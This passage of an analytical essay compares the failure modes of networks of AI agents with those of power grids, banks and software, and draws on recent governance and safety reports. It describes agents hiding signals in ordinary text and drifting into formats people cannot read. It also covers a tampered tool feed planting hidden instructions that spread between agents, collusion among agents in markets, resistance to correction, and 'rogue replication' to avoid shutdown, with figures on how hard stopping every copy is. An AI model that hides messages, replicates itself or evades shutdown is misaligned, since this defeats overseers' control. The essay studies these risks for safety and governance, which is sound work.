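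*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by proposing rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties meant to make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever goals it acquired in training. If this worked, overseers could control an agent's behavior without knowing its goals.

However, the argument compares the observable behavior of a network with the internal workings of a single AI. An overseer can also record and restrict what a single AI does with its tools, and every agent in a network contains a model that is just as hard to read. The network's advantage is that more of the intermediate steps are visible, which helps only while people can understand the messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Gradient Institute's first report, warns that agents may drift toward efficient formats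 that people cannot read, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. Pierucci and colleagues also cite research in which agents hid signals in ordinary-looking text.

Agents may send too many messages for people to check, even if the messages are readable. If 1,000 agents each send one message a minute, they send 1.44 million a day. At ten seconds per message, one person can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 1.44 million would take 500 people. AI could read them instead, but *EAIR* (2026) notes that even strong models are unreliable at working out which agent or step caused a failure.

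Checking each agent separately would not solve this either. Pierucci and colleagues cite market experiments in which AI agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. An audit of one agent might find only that it was pursuing the goal its owner had given it. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that somebody must govern the group as a whole. This supports the remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose, but also suggests that it would be difficult.

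The claim also depends on somebody building the controlled market before the agents need it. Yet the patchwork AGI hypothesis is worrying largely because general AI might arise in a network that nobody designed for that purpose. Tomašev and colleagues add that a sufficiently powerful group of agents might use its resources to resist correction. A network whose operator controls all access could well be easier to govern than one opaque system, but there is much less reason to expect this of an open network.

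### Comparing the properties one by one

The table compares networks of agents with the older systems.

| Property | Grids, banks and software | Networks of AI agents | Does the lesson hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shared dependencies | Many services rely on one database | Many agents rely on the same models, tools and data | Very likely |
| Self-protection that harms the whole | Power plants disconnect, banks hoard cash | Owners cut off agents they distrust | Likely |
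| Links that help up to a point | Neighbors absorb small losses but pass on large ones | Agents outvote random errors but repeat persuasive ones | Likely, but nobody knows where the point is |
| Safeguards that add failures | Health checks remove working machines | Reviewers and repair agents make mistakes too | Likely |
| Sharing reduces the harm to each part | Usually true of loads and unpaid debts | Each agent receives the whole false statement | No |
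| Failed parts are easy to notice | Often true, because they stop responding | A mistaken agent keeps answering fluently | Rarely |
| Parts respond in fixed ways | True of power lines, but not of traders | Agents imitate, adapt and may pursue goals | No |
| Parts correct only errors that designers planned for | True of most equipment | Agents can notice and explain new errors | No, which favors agents |
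| Somebody runs the whole system | Grid operators and clearing houses do | A company runs its own network, but perhaps nobody runs an open one | Only partly |
| Continued operation is good | Almost always | Only if the network is doing something people want | No |

### Lessons that probably carry over

The lesson about hidden shared dependencies is the safest to apply to networks of AI agents. A company may know which model its own agents use, but Reid and colleagues (2026) point out that in an open network it cannot verify which models other agents use. They imagine an attacker who alters a popular online tool, such as a market data feed, so that its answers contain hidden instructions. Within hours, agents at dozens of organizations with no business relationship are following those instructions. The faulty CrowdStrike update reached unconnected computers in a similar way. Those computers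 didn't pass the update on, but the agents would pass on the instructions, because their summaries could include them.

AI also writes a growing share of the tools that agents use. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents can call through a common protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Ron and colleagues found that programs written separately by AI agents often contained the same mistake, so an agent may miss a flaw in a tool because its own model would have made the same mistake.

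Counting agents can be as misleading as counting backups. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. A reputation score based on how many agents vouch for a seller could therefore reflect one owner's opinion.

Self-protection could cause trouble much as it did in the Spanish grid. Reid and colleagues (2026) advise companies to treat unknown agents as potentially hostile and to set conditions for breaking off contact, such as strange behavior. This is sensible for each company, but if thousands set similar conditions, one alarming incident could make them all withdraw at once, including from agents that had done nothing wrong. Banks did this after Lehman Brothers failed, and trading firms did it during the flash crash.

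Adding links between agents probably helps only up to a point, as it does between grids. The best number of links depends on whether random errors or persuasive ones are more common. A company could test for the best number in its own team of agents, but nobody chooses the number for an open network. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents may come to prefer dealing with other AIs, which could create hubs that no one planned. They add that a single update from a model developer could connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once.

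Safeguards can cause failures in aviation, as they can in power plants and software. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) summarizes a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated safeguards sometimes missed a failure or raised a false alarm that led the crew to do the wrong thing. Some automated systems compensated for another system's fault, which could leave the plane in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Hidden connections also made backups fail together. The study covered only flights on which something went wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the same safeguards prevented accidents. But its cases show that a safeguard can hide the problem it is correcting. An AI reviewer that repaired a teammate's work without reporting it could also hide the teammate's errors.

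### Where agents differ from power lines and banks

When a power line fails, the remaining lines divide its load, and when a bank fails, its lenders share its losses. But if one AI agent tells five others something false, each receives the whole statement and the first agent still has it, so adding more agents doesn't reduce the error each one receives.

Some kinds of harm in the older systems also spread without shrinking, such as loan withdrawals between banks and failures along dependency links. Models of these and of epidemics are therefore better guides to how false claims spread than the example of the three power lines.

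Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles every round, it takes 10 rounds to reach a thousand agents and only 20 to reach a million.

True information can also be lost as agents pass it on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as a version for teenagers, and answer ten questions about the original article after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with each rewrite losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers. The model is now very old, and some rewrites may have left details out without adding anything false, but information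 was still lost without any agent breaking down or anyone attacking.

A mistaken agent is also harder to notice than a dead server. Timeouts and circuit breakers react when a service stops answering or reports errors, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may still answer promptly and confidently. In another imagined case from Reid and colleagues (2025), an agent misreads sales of 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. Woods calls such failures "strong and wrong", because a more capable system does more damage when it acts on a false understanding of the world.

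Engineers have faced the problem of false information from part of a system before, as with the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. The usual remedy is to compare several answers and accept the majority, but this fails when most of the agents are copies that make the same mistake.

Agents also change their behavior in response to one another, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheats. In experiments described in *The CASE Framework* (2026), groups of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions, as well as biases that no agent had individually. In a study by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, agents played a game that rewarded cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined,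 while groups of Gemini agents were often below 60%. These are old models, but the result suggests that we can't predict what a network will do from a map of who talks to whom.

Traders, like AI agents, watch one another and adapt to the rules. In this respect, finance is the older system most like a network of agents, so its lessons about panic selling and badly designed trading halts may apply better than lessons about overloaded wires.

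The ability to adapt also gives agents an advantage. Unlike a power line that is about to fail, an agent can warn others of trouble, and in Vaid's experiments one early warning from an honest agent prevented most of the cheating. An agent can also explain an error that no designer foresaw, as Perrow wanted the people closest to a failure to do.

So far, agents use this ability unreliably. Xie and colleagues found that agents almost never dropped a false claim once they had accepted it. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Better models may catch more errors, but they may also be more persuasive when wrong.

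### Networks that nobody runs

A grid operator can order a power station to change its output, and a clearing house can demand more collateral from a bank. Whether anyone could exercise similar control over AI agents depends on who deployed them. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organization controls every agent and can stop them all. In a shared setting, several organizations accept common rules, but none can stop another's agents alone. In an open setting, no authority can require agents to identify themselves or shut down.

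The open setting is still mostly a forecast. Reid and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. A typical customer service system passed a query and all its background from one agent to another, and often only one agent was active at a time. Such a system is closer to Perrow's assembly line than to a nuclear plant. The exceptions included coding agents that start their own helper agents, and personal agents that act for consumers on the open internet.

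Someone may be able to intervene even in an open network. Many agents depend on a few model suppliers. This dependence lets one flaw affect many agents, but it also means the suppliers could stop those agents by cutting off access. But suppliers cannot cut off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

### When resilience makes a system harder to stop

The deepest difference is in what counts as a failure. Engineers treat an outage as a failure, so they want a system to keep working despite damage. This assumes the system is doing something people want. Suppose a network of pricing agents has settled on unfairly high prices. Every agent responds promptly, no queue builds up, and nothing triggers an alarm. If the network degrades gracefully, a regulator who removes a tenth of the agents may end only a tenth of the overcharging.

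The features that would have kept the stations in Baran's study connected after an attack would also help a harmful network of AI agents survive attempts to shut it down.

Suppose a shutdown order stops each agent 99% of the time, independently of the others. In a network of 1,000 agents, an average of ten will keep running, and the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, the order could fail on no more than about one agent in 100,000. If the ten remaining agents can copy themselves, they need fewer than seven doublings to become 1,000 again.

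Stopping every agent is necessary only if a few survivors could carry on the harmful work. If the network needs 30 different specialists and has no substitute for any of them, removing one is enough. A shop with 30 necessary services is unreliable for the same reason, but here the unreliability would help the people trying to stop the network. A network that depends on scarce specialists may be fairly easy to disable, at least until other agents learn the missing skill, while one made of interchangeable agents is much harder to disable.

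| | One AI in one place | Many copies of one model | A network of different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine breaks | Everything stops | Little changes | The network loses a skill, unless another agent has it |
| A model has a flaw | Everything is affected | Every copy is affected | Only agents that share the flaw are affected |
| People want to stop it | They need to reach one place | They need to reach every copy, unless one supplier hosts them all | They need to reach many owners or find a part the rest cannot replace |

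A single AI is the easiest to stop, if its operator is willing and the AI cannot interfere. But if hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on it, switching it off causes the total outage that distribution is supposed to prevent, so the operator may wait too long. With a network, people can remove the harmful agents and keep the useful ones, if they can tell them apart.

Many copies of one model can combine the weaknesses of centralized and distributed systems. A single flaw can make all the copies behave harmfully at once, and if they run on computers with many different owners, someone has to stop each copy separately. This danger is more realistic than a network of different agents, because current teams of AI agents rely heavily on copies.

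A single AI could also become many. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids shutdown. They say this would take a very capable model, and present it as a risk to prepare for. They recommend limits on spending, computing resources and the number of copies, but these limits work only where somebody controls those resources.

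### What nobody has measured

No record exists of how large networks of AI agents fail, whereas researchers who studied blackouts and nuclear plants could draw on records of real failures. Vaid's largest networks had 256 agents, and most other experiments with live teams are far smaller. Gu's test had a million agents but covered only one kind of attack.

A short history without accidents is weak evidence that a network of AI agents is safe. A network with a 0.3% daily chance of a cascade would average about one a year, but would still get through 1,000 days without one about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000). If the sizes of cascades follow a power law, as the sizes of blackouts seem to, the worst one may also be much larger than any seen so far.

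Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose collecting reports of harmful events from developers and users, as health care and transport do, because many of AI's risks appear only after release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes similar proposals based on nuclear power and aviation. But people can report only the events they recognize. Two planes that pass too close together are an obvious near miss, while Maas points out that it may be unclear what a near miss with AI looks like, so there may be few warnings before a serious accident. Companies may also choose not to report events, to avoid revealing how their systems work.

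There is also no agreed way to measure how tightly agents are coupled. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" as a danger and associates it with agents that are "too close and too similar", but closeness and similarity are separate problems with different remedies. Slowing down messages gives people time to stop an error from spreading, and using different models makes agents less likely to share a flaw, but neither remedy solves the other problem.

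*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes indicators of when individually reliable agents become unstable as a group. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had expressed the hope that researchers might someday turn theories like Perrow's into quantitative principles for AI. Xie and colleagues' growth condition comes closest. But its values depend on the message as well as the network, and in Vaid's networks cheating spread on one problem but not on another.

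Any measurement may also go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues (2026) give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few similar agents. Six months later it may be competing with dozens of faster agents for the same few places, and the earlier tests will be a poor guide to how it behaves.
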